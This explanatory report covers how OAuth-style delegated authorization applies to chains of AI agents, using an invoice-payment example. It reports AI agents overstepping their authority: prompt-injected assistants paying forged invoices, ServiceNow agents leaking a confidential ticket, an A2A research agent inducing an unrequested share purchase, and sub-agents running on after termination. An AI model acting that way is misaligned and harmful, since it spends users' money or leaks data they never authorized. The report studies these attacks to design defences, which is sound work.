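# Authorizing chains of AI agents: when a single grant is enough and when delegation needs narrowing permissions, a preserved purpose and separate approval

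## How software is given permission to act for a person

Delegated authorization lets a program use part of a person's access to a service without receiving that person's password. For example, it can let a calendar application read appointments stored by another company. The usual standard for it on the web is OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012.

This practice now has to serve AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call to complete a task, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards organisation, argues that an agent is still an ordinary client application to the service that receives its requests. Problems arise when an agent passes work to other agents, because they can do little of it without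 some of the first agent's access. For now, the IETF is trying to adapt its existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth and existing standards for identifying running software to agents instead of defining new protocols. An IETF working group has since adopted this draft and is continuing it under a new name.

### Tokens instead of passwords

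Before OAuth, a person who wanted an application to fetch her data from another service gave the application her password for that service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this practice. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gets far more access than it needs. To cut off one application, the person has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes all the data the password protects.

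OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do there. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts. This server checks the printing service's request for access, obtains her agreement and issues the printing service a token for the photos. The printing service never learns her password. Each token has a lifetime and a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits.

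Suppose Ana asks an assistant to pay the supplier invoices in her mailbox, up to €500 each and €2,000 in total. In version A, the assistant is a single agent that reads the mail and calls the payment service itself. In version B, the assistant delegates to an invoice-reading agent and a payments agent that another company runs.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority one can name, limit and record. Ana is a principal in both versions, and so is the assistant once it has its own credentials. *Bounded Agents* (2026) classes an agent as a principal with credentials and permissions "but no independent intent". Any authority the assistant has over Ana's money comes from what she wanted done with it.

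In version A the assistant needs two tokens, one for reading messages and one for payments. Each token has an audience, the service for which the authorization server issued it. The first token's audience is the mail service, and the second's is the payment service. A program has to show a token to every service it calls, and a dishonest or compromised service could try that token somewhere else. A payment service that checks audiences will reject a token meant for the mail service, but not all services check. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, reports that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome to use.

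Ana's limits of €500 and €2,000 have no effect unless some component refuses payments that exceed them. That component, the enforcement point, sits outside the model and allows or refuses each action before it happens. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist in their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that an instruction in the prompt is not an enforcement point, because a model follows its instructions only with some probability and leaves no record of a policy decision. Similarly, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, would prefer a flight-booking service to store the traveller's credit card and hold the agent to an explicit spending limit, rather than have the traveller put the card details in the agent's prompt and tell it to respect the budget.

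Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the enforcement point and find that a check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the service is harder to get around. The payment service in Ana's case can reliably count the euros spent, but it may lack the information that she meant to allow payments only to suppliers.

### Who is calling, and in whose name

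Authentication establishes who a caller is, while authorization determines what that caller may do. Even when the payment service has confirmed that it is dealing with Ana's assistant, there may be no good reason to let the assistant send €700 to a stranger.

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy, including a thief. DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specify, is one way to prevent this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. The program holds a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the program signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service refuses the request unless the signature is valid and comes from the key tied to the token, so a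 copied token is useless without the private key. DPoP does not protect against malicious code running inside the client application, which can use the private key there. Fett and colleagues rule that case out of scope.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation by whom the token identifies. If the assistant impersonates Ana, the payment service receives a token that identifies only Ana, and it cannot tell the assistant from her. Under delegation, the token identifies both, with one field for Ana as the subject and another, "act" (for actor), for the assistant as the party acting for her. Impersonation removes the evidence of who acted, but it need not widen access, since the authorization server can restrict the token's scope and duration as it can for any other token.

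*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, illustrates the loss with a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing it for both of them, and the club cannot tell afterwards which of the two came. The report counts a grant as delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately and an observer can attribute its use to the receiver. Much current practice does not meet this standard. South notes that services often log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them. If Ana's assistant paid a forged invoice in this case, the payment log would record that Ana paid it.

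### What counts as a hop

A hop is one transfer of authority from one principal to another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference architecture, records each hop in six parts: the actor who delegates, the actor who receives, the permitted scope, any budgets and obligations, how long the grant is valid, and a link to the earlier grant it derives from. When the assistant in version B engages the payments agent, the record would name the two agents, permit payments of up to €500 each, set a budget of €2,000, expire perhaps that evening, and link to Ana's grant to the assistant. The architecture also requires that no grant exceed the one it derives from, a rule known as attenuation.

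Version A is single-hop authorization because authority passes only once, from Ana to the assistant. The assistant uses that authority to call the payment service but passes none on. Version B is multi-hop delegation because the assistant also passes authority to each of the two other agents. This creates two delegation chains, which are ordered lists of the principals through which authority passed. Each chain has two hops, and they share the first. If the payments agent gave a currency-conversion agent access to the money, that chain would have three hops.

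The number of times a model runs does not affect the number of hops. Suppose the assistant in version A calls its language model ten times, once per invoice, with a fresh prompt each time but the same payment token. There is still only one hop, even if its developers call these ten sub-agents, because the payment service receives one token from one client, Ana has one permission to revoke, and no new principal has gained any power over her account. If the assistant starts a helper and gets it a payment credential of its own, that adds a second hop, even if the helper uses the same model on the same machine. Giving another program a copy of a bearer token also adds a hop, but an awkward one, because the payment service receives the same token either way.

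Other writers count hops differently. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a limit of zero forbids an agent to delegate onward and a limit of one permits a single hop, so Ana's own grant to the assistant is not counted. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, uses "hop" for every step of execution, including a call to a function or a tool. This usage suits tracing causes but seems less helpful for deciding who needs which permission, since most of those steps transfer no authority. Surapani and colleagues handle the difference by drawing two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can flow. Ten model calls under one credential add nothing to the first graph but may add a good deal to the second, because text read during one call can be passed to the next.

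With more than one hop, the caller that a service can authenticate is no longer the party that the user authorized. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes this for three agents in a row. The third agent has to authenticate the second and also check that the request stays within the authority set earlier in the workflow, because neither check can replace the other. In version B, the payment service receives the request from a payments agent that Ana may never have heard of. That agent may also belong to a different trust domain. A trust domain is a set of systems that accept the same authorization server or the same signing keys, so the servers that vouch for Ana and for the payments agent would not automatically trust each other.

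### The confused deputy

Software can misuse its authority even when that authority was delegated only once and the software isn't malicious. The standard example happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory named SYSX. The staff had the compiler record statistics on which language features customers used in a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT, and gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named (SYSX)BILL, which held the billing information. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because it had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

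Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The compiler could not refuse all file names in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there, and a special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the permissions of whoever had started it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

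Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not have given the compiler that file as the place to write the output.

Gallo reduces the case to four conditions: a user lacks the privilege to perform a particular operation on a particular resource; a second program, the deputy, has that privilege; the user sends the deputy a request; and the deputy exercises the privilege because of that request. The definition doesn't require a stolen credential or a bug in the access check, so binding the token to a key doesn't solve the problem. The key proves that the rightful holder is presenting the token, but the program that did the damage at Tymshare was the rightful holder.

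### Prompt injection

Agents face the same problem through prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. Suppose a message in Ana's mailbox looks like an invoice and tells the reader to pay €480 into a new account. The sender has no power over Ana's money, but her assistant does, and it pays because of the message. Gallo's conditions fit, though the third fits less well because the sender never addressed a request to the assistant in any technical sense. Surapani and colleagues regard this as one of the real differences from the older cases, because the hostile request arrives as content in an email or a document and a probabilistic model decides what to do with it.

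The checks described so far would not stop this payment. The assistant's token is genuine and correctly names Ana and the assistant, and the assistant holds the key. An enforcement point that applied Ana's two limits would allow this payment and three more like it, then block the fifth for exceeding the €2,000 total.

Hardy's remedy, that the compiler's user should supply the authority along with the file name, applies only partly to the assistant. A supplier cannot be expected to provide the authority for a payment, because an invoice is meant to let an outsider name an account and an amount to be paid on somebody else's authority. Some of the assistant's instructions have to come from strangers, so it needs a way to tell an invoice that Ana owes from one that she does not.

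In version B, the forged message can cause harm further down the chain from where it entered. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorizes only a summary of the invoices in an inbox. The first agent reads a message with a hidden payment request and passes the request to a finance agent, but not the read-only restriction. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. The service at the end of the chain authenticates its caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

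## Authorizing one agent for one request

In version A, Ana's assistant gets both its mail token and its payment token through the authorization code flow, a procedure that web applications used long before there were AI agents. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this flow whenever a user delegates access to an agent.

### From consent to payment

For the payment token, the flow runs as follows.

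1. The assistant generates a random secret, called the verifier, and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the secret.
2. It opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser. The request includes the assistant's client ID, the hash, the permission it wants and the service where it will use that permission.
3. Ana logs in, reads what the assistant is requesting and approves it.
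4. The authorization server redirects the browser to the assistant with an authorization code, a short string that works once.
5. The assistant sends the code and the verifier straight to the authorization server, without using the browser, and authenticates itself with its own credentials. The server checks that the verifier matches the hash from step 2 and returns an access token.
6. The assistant attaches the token to a request to pay an invoice. The payment service checks the token, compares the payment with the permission, and pays or refuses.

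The browser receives a code instead of the token because other software has more chances to read what passes through the browser. Anyone who intercepts the code still can't exchange it for the token without the verifier. This safeguard is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

Ana logs in at step 3, and the assistant logs in separately at step 5. Kasselman and colleagues want Ana to use a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and the assistant to use a short-lived credential instead of a fixed secret. They also forbid giving the language model any credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose them. The model only chooses a tool and fills in the amount and the payee, and ordinary program code around the model attaches the token.

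An access token for this job might last ten minutes. For longer work, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens without sending Ana back to the consent page. The payment service never receives the refresh token, but a thief would usually prefer it to the access token because it lasts longer.

### The fields of the token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed records with named fields. Ana's payment token could contain these:

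| Field | Value in version A | What the payment service can verify |
|---|---|---|
| "iss" (issuer) | Ana's authorization server | Whether it trusts this issuer, and whose key should match the signature |
| "sub" (subject) | Ana | Whose account and limits apply |
| "act" (actor) | The assistant | Which program is acting for Ana |
| "aud" (audience) | The payment service | That the issuer meant the token for this service, not for the mail service |
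| "exp" (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue | That the permission is still current |
| "scope" | "payments" | That the grant covers this kind of operation |

The signature covers every field, so the assistant cannot extend the expiry or swap Ana for another customer. Some authorization servers issue a random string instead. The payment service then has to look up what the string stands for on the authorization server, a procedure called introspection. This requires an extra request each time but gives an up-to-date answer.

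Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in a different field, "client_id", and keep the user in "sub". The "act" field comes from the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, which also allows one actor to be nested inside another for longer chains. If each agent has its own client ID, "client_id" and "act" carry the same information. But when a company runs many agents under one client ID, only a separate "act" entry for each agent would distinguish them.

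As an illustration, Deville estimates in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* that a company of 100 employees who each use three AI products could run 3,000 agent instances a day. Even with only two agents, a log that records both under the same name can't show which of them acted.

These fields show that Ana authorized the assistant to make payments and that the assistant is making one, but not that she has heard of this invoice.

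### An amount and a payee instead of "payments"

A scope is only a label. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), observe that a label is enough for reading a user's profile but cannot express a transfer of €45 to one particular merchant. Their standard adds a parameter, "authorization_details", that holds structured descriptions of what the client wants to do. For one of Ana's invoices, the assistant could send this:

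```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "320.00"},
  "creditorName": "Northside Paper",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(the supplier's account number)"}
}
```

The authorization server uses these details to ask for Ana's consent in step 3 and can then copy them into the token. In step 6 the payment service can refuse a payment of €321, or a payment of €320 to a different account.

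The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type, includes a field the type does not define, or omits a required field. A misspelt payment limit therefore causes an error instead of granting permission for unlimited payments. Developers have to be careful with lists because one object covers every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" covers reading and writing both. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

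The request in step 2 also passes through the browser, where someone could alter the amount. If a client needs to prevent this, Lodderstedt and colleagues advise signing the request or sending the details directly to the authorization server beforehand.

A description of one exact payment doesn't suit Ana very well, because she gave a single instruction for all her invoices and would have to return to the consent page for each one. But the standard lets whoever designs the service choose the fields, so the payment service could define a type for standing instructions, with a maximum of €500 per payment and €2,000 in total, and a list of supplier accounts. That list would block the forged €480 invoice described earlier, which met both of Ana's limits but named a new account. It would also block the first payment to a genuine new supplier until Ana added the account. The service would have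 to count the total against Ana's grant rather than each token, because otherwise every refreshed token would allow another €2,000.

Such a type only works if the agent's developers know about it. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RFC 9396 defines no metadata describing the types, so clients depend on agreements made elsewhere. Zehavi's draft would let clients look up these descriptions. That would help an agent that encounters a new service during a task, whereas a banking app can have its few types built in. RFC 9396 also leaves open how to decide whether one description permits less than another. For example, "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. This matters little while one agent holds one token, but it becomes a problem when someone has to narrow the token for a second agent.

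### The rules for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the part of the agent that calls it is an MCP client. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, treats the server as an ordinary OAuth-protected service and the client as an ordinary OAuth application. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the July revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly clarifies how established ones apply to agents.

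Suppose the payment service offers its functions as an MCP server. The assistant first calls it without a token. The server refuses the call and points the assistant to a document that names its authorization server. It should also list the scopes the call requires. The assistant then goes through the authorization code flow, in which it must use PKCE and name the MCP server as where it will use the token. The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

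If the response names an issuer, the client must also check that it matches the authorization server where the request began. An agent with many tools deals with many authorization servers, and without this check a malicious server could trick the agent into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client would send the verifier along with the code. Some risk remains because the July rules recommend, but do not yet require, that authorization servers include their name.

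A token can start with few permissions and gain more later. If the assistant attempts an operation that its token does not cover, the server refuses and lists the missing scopes, and the assistant requests a new token. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to request the new scopes together with those they had requested before, so that they keep the earlier ones. This is convenient, but a long-running agent's token tends to accumulate permissions, and no built-in mechanism removes them. If a server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server has published. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake.

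The rules also make authorization optional, and a tool that runs on Ana's own computer and communicates through standard input and output gets its credentials from its environment instead. The core rules don't build on Rich Authorization Requests, so those rules alone would again reduce Ana's limits to a scope.

#### Why a tool must not forward its token

Suppose now that an independent company runs the MCP server, which calls Ana's bank to make the payment. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for this call, issued by the bank's own authorization server. It forbids the simplest design, which would be to pass the assistant's token on to the bank.

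Forwarding works only if the bank skips the audience check, and then an attacker who breaks into one service can get into the others. The Model Context Protocol adds that the bank's log may name the wrong party, and that controls such as rate limits may fail because they depend on the token's audience. With a separate token, the bank at least knows it is dealing with the tool company. But if that token lets the company act for Ana, authority has been passed on again, and version A now has a second hop.

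Separate tokens don't protect Ana if an attacker can get access without her consent. Some MCP servers use a single client ID at the bank for all the agents they serve. After Ana has approved that ID once, the bank's authorization server may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can register a new client with the MCP server, give its own address as the destination for the authorization code, and get Ana to click a link. Because her browser still has the cookie, the bank shows no consent page, and the attacker receives a code it can exchange for access in her name. The MCP server can prevent this by showing its own consent page for each client, with the client's name and the address that will receive the code, before it contacts the bank.

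### What one hop makes easy

Ana approves the assistant named on the consent page, and that same assistant makes the payment. The authorization server has details of the user, agent, service, permission and duration before it issues anything, so it can refuse or narrow the whole grant at that point. If Ana changes her mind about payments, she has one grant to revoke. Even Deville, who considers OAuth unsuitable for large populations of agents, thinks MCP works quite well within a single security boundary.

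Revocation may take a few minutes to take effect. A payment service that checks signatures itself instead of using introspection keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Ten-minute tokens limit the delay to ten minutes, which is why Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Each agent also needs its own grant so that Ana can stop one without stopping the others.

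### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves copied data from hundreds of companies using stolen OAuth tokens that had been issued to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. Each company had authorized Drift to access its customer records in Salesforce. Drift called Salesforce directly, so there was only one hop.

According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the security firm Mandiant investigated and found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March to June 2025, later got into Drift's cloud environment, and took customers' tokens from there. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the exports of data from those customers' Salesforce accounts to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves counted the records in each account, exported large volumes,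 and searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems, which a company's customers sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from it.

Estimates of the number of victims depend on what is counted. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an unsigned list of public disclosures, names 31, one of which lost only the contents of an email account. Larsen, Google's analyst, told CyberScoop of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations" and later told The Record of at least 700 victims. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the extortion group claimed 760 companies and 1.5 billion records, but extortionists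 have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The most reliable figures are the few dozen named companies and Larsen's estimate of about 700.

An audience check would not have helped, because the thieves presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce. Tying each token to a key, as DPoP does, would have helped only if Drift had kept the private keys somewhere the intruder could not use them. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, since the thieves could not have exported support cases with a token that only allowed Drift to add sales leads. Shorter token lifetimes might also have helped. The exports went on for at least ten days, so the thieves either had tokens that lasted that long or could keep obtaining new ones. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

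Revocation worked, but it came late. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens together. Drift also held tokens for its customers' email, and the thieves had used some of them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens too. Each grant could be revoked in one place, but customers had granted Drift access at several services, so revoking one grant left the others in place.

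Attackers have continued to use this method. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) lists two more software suppliers, Gainsight and Klue, whose stolen tokens or secrets gave attackers access to customers' Salesforce accounts. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the June 2026 Klue breach had affected them. SC Media also describes a variant without theft, in which attackers tricked Salesforce users into authorizing a malicious application, a mistake that the consent page cannot protect users from.

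### Untrusted text

The forged invoice in Ana's mailbox can get paid without a stolen token or a malicious application. Keeping credentials away from the model doesn't prevent the payment, because the program attaches the token to whatever payment the model chooses.

The damage depends on how specific the permission is. With the scope "payments" and no other limit, the forger can take whatever the account holds. Ana's limits cap the loss at €2,000. A list of approved accounts prevents the loss entirely unless the forger's account is on it, which could happen if the assistant draws up the list from the invoices in the mailbox. Ana would then see the forger's account on the consent page, under a supplier's name that the forger chose because she would recognise it. To catch the forgery, she would have to compare the account number with one from an earlier invoice or call the supplier, because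 no field in the token records where the number came from.

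## What fails when one agent passes work to another

In version B, Ana's assistant asks the invoice-reading agent for a list of what she owes, then sends that list to the other company's payments agent. Authority travels along this chain as tokens, and information as messages the agents write for each other. Ordinary OAuth does nothing to keep the two consistent.

In what Surapani and colleagues call the transitive delegation problem, an orchestrator (the agent that divides up a task) gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. Each program authenticates successfully, but nothing connects the final action with what the user authorized. Surapani and colleagues criticize agent systems for often passing authority along without narrowing it, not for passing it along at all.

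The case from their review in which a user wanted only a summary of invoices breaks down into six steps:

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorizes an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message from an outsider | Nothing yet, since reading mail is the task |
| 3 | The message asks for a payment or for data to be forwarded | A stranger's text reaches the model as a possible instruction |
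| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent | The read-only limit gets lost |
| 5 | The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and pays | The chain can spend money, although a summary requires only reading |
| 6 | The payment service authenticates its caller | It cannot tell that an email prompted the payment |

The same email would have achieved little against a single agent that could only read mail. That agent would have had no payment token, so the payment service would have refused it. In the chain, a second agent supplies that token.

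### More authority than the subtask needs

Suppose the invoice-reading agent finds four genuine invoices that total €1,300. The payments agent needs permission to pay those four. If the assistant hands over a copy of its own token, the payments agent can spend €2,000 and choose the payees. The invoice-reading agent may also get access to the whole mailbox when it needs only messages from suppliers.

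An agent that passes on all its authority with a subtask breaks a rule stated in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), that it must grant permission only for the resources the subtask requires. The paper also points out that an agent may be able to do a task but unable to judge which other agents to trust with it, so it might have to consult an outside verifier before it delegates.

With one agent, the authorization server could check the requested permission against Ana's consent before issuing a token. When the assistant gives another agent a copy of that token, neither Ana nor the server takes part, and nobody checks how much of the permission the subtask needs.

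Surapani and colleagues found no built-in way to narrow authority between agents in the three set-ups they examined: MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and an illustrative workflow between two companies. On Bedrock, one agent calls another under permissions that the operator gave to a role in advance, rather than under a reduced share of what the user granted. The researchers rated MCP and Bedrock from published documentation. Developers could add their own narrowing to either.

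### Limits that disappear in a summary

The assistant has Ana's own words, while the payments agent has only what the assistant wrote. If the assistant writes "Pay these four invoices; Ana would like to keep each under €500", it has turned her limit into a preference. The limit still holds if the token contains it and the payment service enforces it. An instruction such as "leave out anything I have disputed" is more fragile because it probably exists only as text.

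In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 1,296 trials. In each trial, a model reviewed an office task and correctly identified a condition that had to be met first, such as a security approval before a document could leave the company. A second model call wrote a handoff note, and a third used the note to choose an action, without access to the full policy.

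When the note carried the condition over directly, the condition always survived, and the third call never chose a forbidden action. Compressing the condition through several simulated handoffs weakened or removed it in 97.2% of trials and led to forbidden actions in 31.9%. Notes that left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out weakened the condition less often, in 76.7% of trials, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. This suggests that a note that mentions the approval but treats it as a formality may do more harm than a vague one.

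The experiment shows that rewriting can remove a limit even when the first agent understood it correctly and nobody attacked the system. But these percentages don't measure how often working systems fail, because the tasks were synthetic and some of the notes came from prompts that added a deadline or an apparent consensus. The model that chose the action also had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it.

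Sun and colleagues also reran 64 handoff notes, nearly all damaged, with an added instruction to check for authorization. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the notes did not change, so the next agent in a longer chain could receive the same damaged note without the instruction.

Ordinary technical details get lost in the same way. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, an orchestrator asked a coding agent for a program to review contracts but left out the name of the field that would contain each contract. The coding agent tried three other names, so the finished program never read the contracts. Programs built for this compliance task scored 0.18 on average when such a detail was lost and 0.44 otherwise. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models, which could lose more details and also write worse code. A single agent avoids this loss because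 it reads the specification and writes the code itself.

In version A, a component that reviews payments before they go out could compare them with Ana's original instruction in the assistant's conversation. The payments company can compare a payment only with the assistant's summary, so if the summary is wrong, even a correctly performed check will approve the wrong payment.

### A known caller and an unknown customer

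Suppose the payments company sends all its customers' payments under one credential. The payment service can confirm that a request comes from the company, but not whether a transfer from Ana's account is made on behalf of Ana or of another customer who has persuaded the payments agent to spend Ana's money. Like Hardy's compiler, the payments agent has authority from several sources and no reliable way to show which one it is using.

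In version A, the token named both Ana and the assistant, so the payment service could apply the limits she had set for that assistant. Now the service has only the name of a company that Ana may never have dealt with.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it passes every formal check. In their example, an email service receives a valid token and a message for an outside address. Without information about the chain of agents, the service must either block all outside mail or let this message through.

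The gap appears to be common. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. One reason may be that many agents lack their own identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures indicating that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

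Separate keys would identify the agents but not the person at the start of the chain. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one hop well. For longer chains, they found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain verify the path back to that person.

### Authority that outlives the task

Suppose Ana cancels the job at noon. In version A, she revokes one grant, and the assistant's last token expires within ten minutes. In version B, the payments agent may have a token from its own company's authorization server that lasts until evening, or may already have queued payments. Ana's revocation stops the assistant, but the basic arrangement has no mechanism for passing the revocation on to the payments agent.

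*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent whose sub-agents "continue running invisibly and ungoverned" after an operator terminates it. Losing the supervisor may make matters worse, since it may have held the only list of the agents it started. The paper recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt its sub-agents.

An expiry time solves only part of the problem. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after its task is complete, or can expire halfway through and force a renewal without anyone re-establishing the token's purpose. A call that was legitimate as the first step of a task may not be as the fiftieth. They consider how to extend a revocation to sub-agents, stored data and calls that are already waiting an unsolved problem.

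South also suggests limiting the number of operations, because an agent can do a great deal before a token expires. A token for four payments would stop working after the fourth, even if news of Ana's cancellation never arrived, but the payments agent could still make all four after she had cancelled. With one agent, the authorization server that issued the token also held the record of whether Ana's permission was still valid. In the chain, the server that renews the payments agent's token may not have access to that record.

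### Three documented cases

Some delegation failures need no attacker, such as a limit lost in an honest summary or a sub-agent left running. The next three cases are attacks that researchers have demonstrated on systems with several agents, and all three began with hostile text. They could therefore be seen as failures to resist prompt injection, with delegation incidental. One can test this view by assuming that the agent obeys the hostile text completely and asking whether narrower authority would still have prevented the harm.

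Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an attack blocked by limiting access to what the task needs. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to comply with the invitation's request, but the enforcement point refuses access to the salary records because the task covers only reading the calendar. The enforcement point does not have to recognise the invitation as malicious.

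#### ServiceNow: an administrator's authority

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal support requests. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another to help with a task. The security firm AppOmni showed how someone with no part in a task could exploit this (reported by The Hacker News, November 2025).

AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up a ServiceNow user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

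The attack misused the administrator's authority, because Now Assist agents by default run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. Nothing checked the recruited agent's actions against the administrator's request. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but ServiceNow's answer leaves little doubt that the agents work as described.

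Narrower authority would have prevented this leak. Categorising a ticket requires reading that ticket and perhaps changing its category. A recruited agent with only those permissions could not have opened the confidential ticket, and the attacker could at most have caused their own ticket to be miscategorised. AppOmni's advice to separate agents into teams by task is a coarser form of the same measure. As AppOmni acknowledges, this separation reduces the risk but does not remove it, because hostile text can still lead agents to use any tool within the team.

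#### Unit 42: the delegating agent's own authority

In late 2025 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack by one agent on the agent that had delegated work to it. A user asked a financial assistant, which could see the user's portfolio and buy shares, for market news. The financial assistant passed the request to a remote research assistant that the attacker controlled. The two agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors work together and remember earlier messages in a session.

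The research assistant sent back extra instructions before delivering the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The researchers saw this in a developer's view of the system, but a customer using an ordinary chat window would probably have seen only the news.

The misused trading permission belonged to the financial assistant, which had delegated the work, and nothing checked that a purchase followed from a request by the user. Limiting the research assistant's permissions would not have helped, because it never had permission to trade. If the financial assistant had given up its trading permission while it fetched the news, it could not have bought the shares. That would have reduced the wider risk but not removed it, because the assistant would need the permission back whenever the user wanted to trade, and a hostile reply could then influence which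 shares it bought.

The objection is stronger against Unit 42's other demonstration, in which the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant revealed its own instructions, a description of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Restricting its trading permission would have made no difference, since it already had this information and needed only to reply. Giving it less of the conversation would have reduced how much it revealed.

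No vendor issued a fix, and Unit 42 reports no vulnerability in A2A itself. Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, which would not be the case in version B.

#### Coding agents: permission to write files

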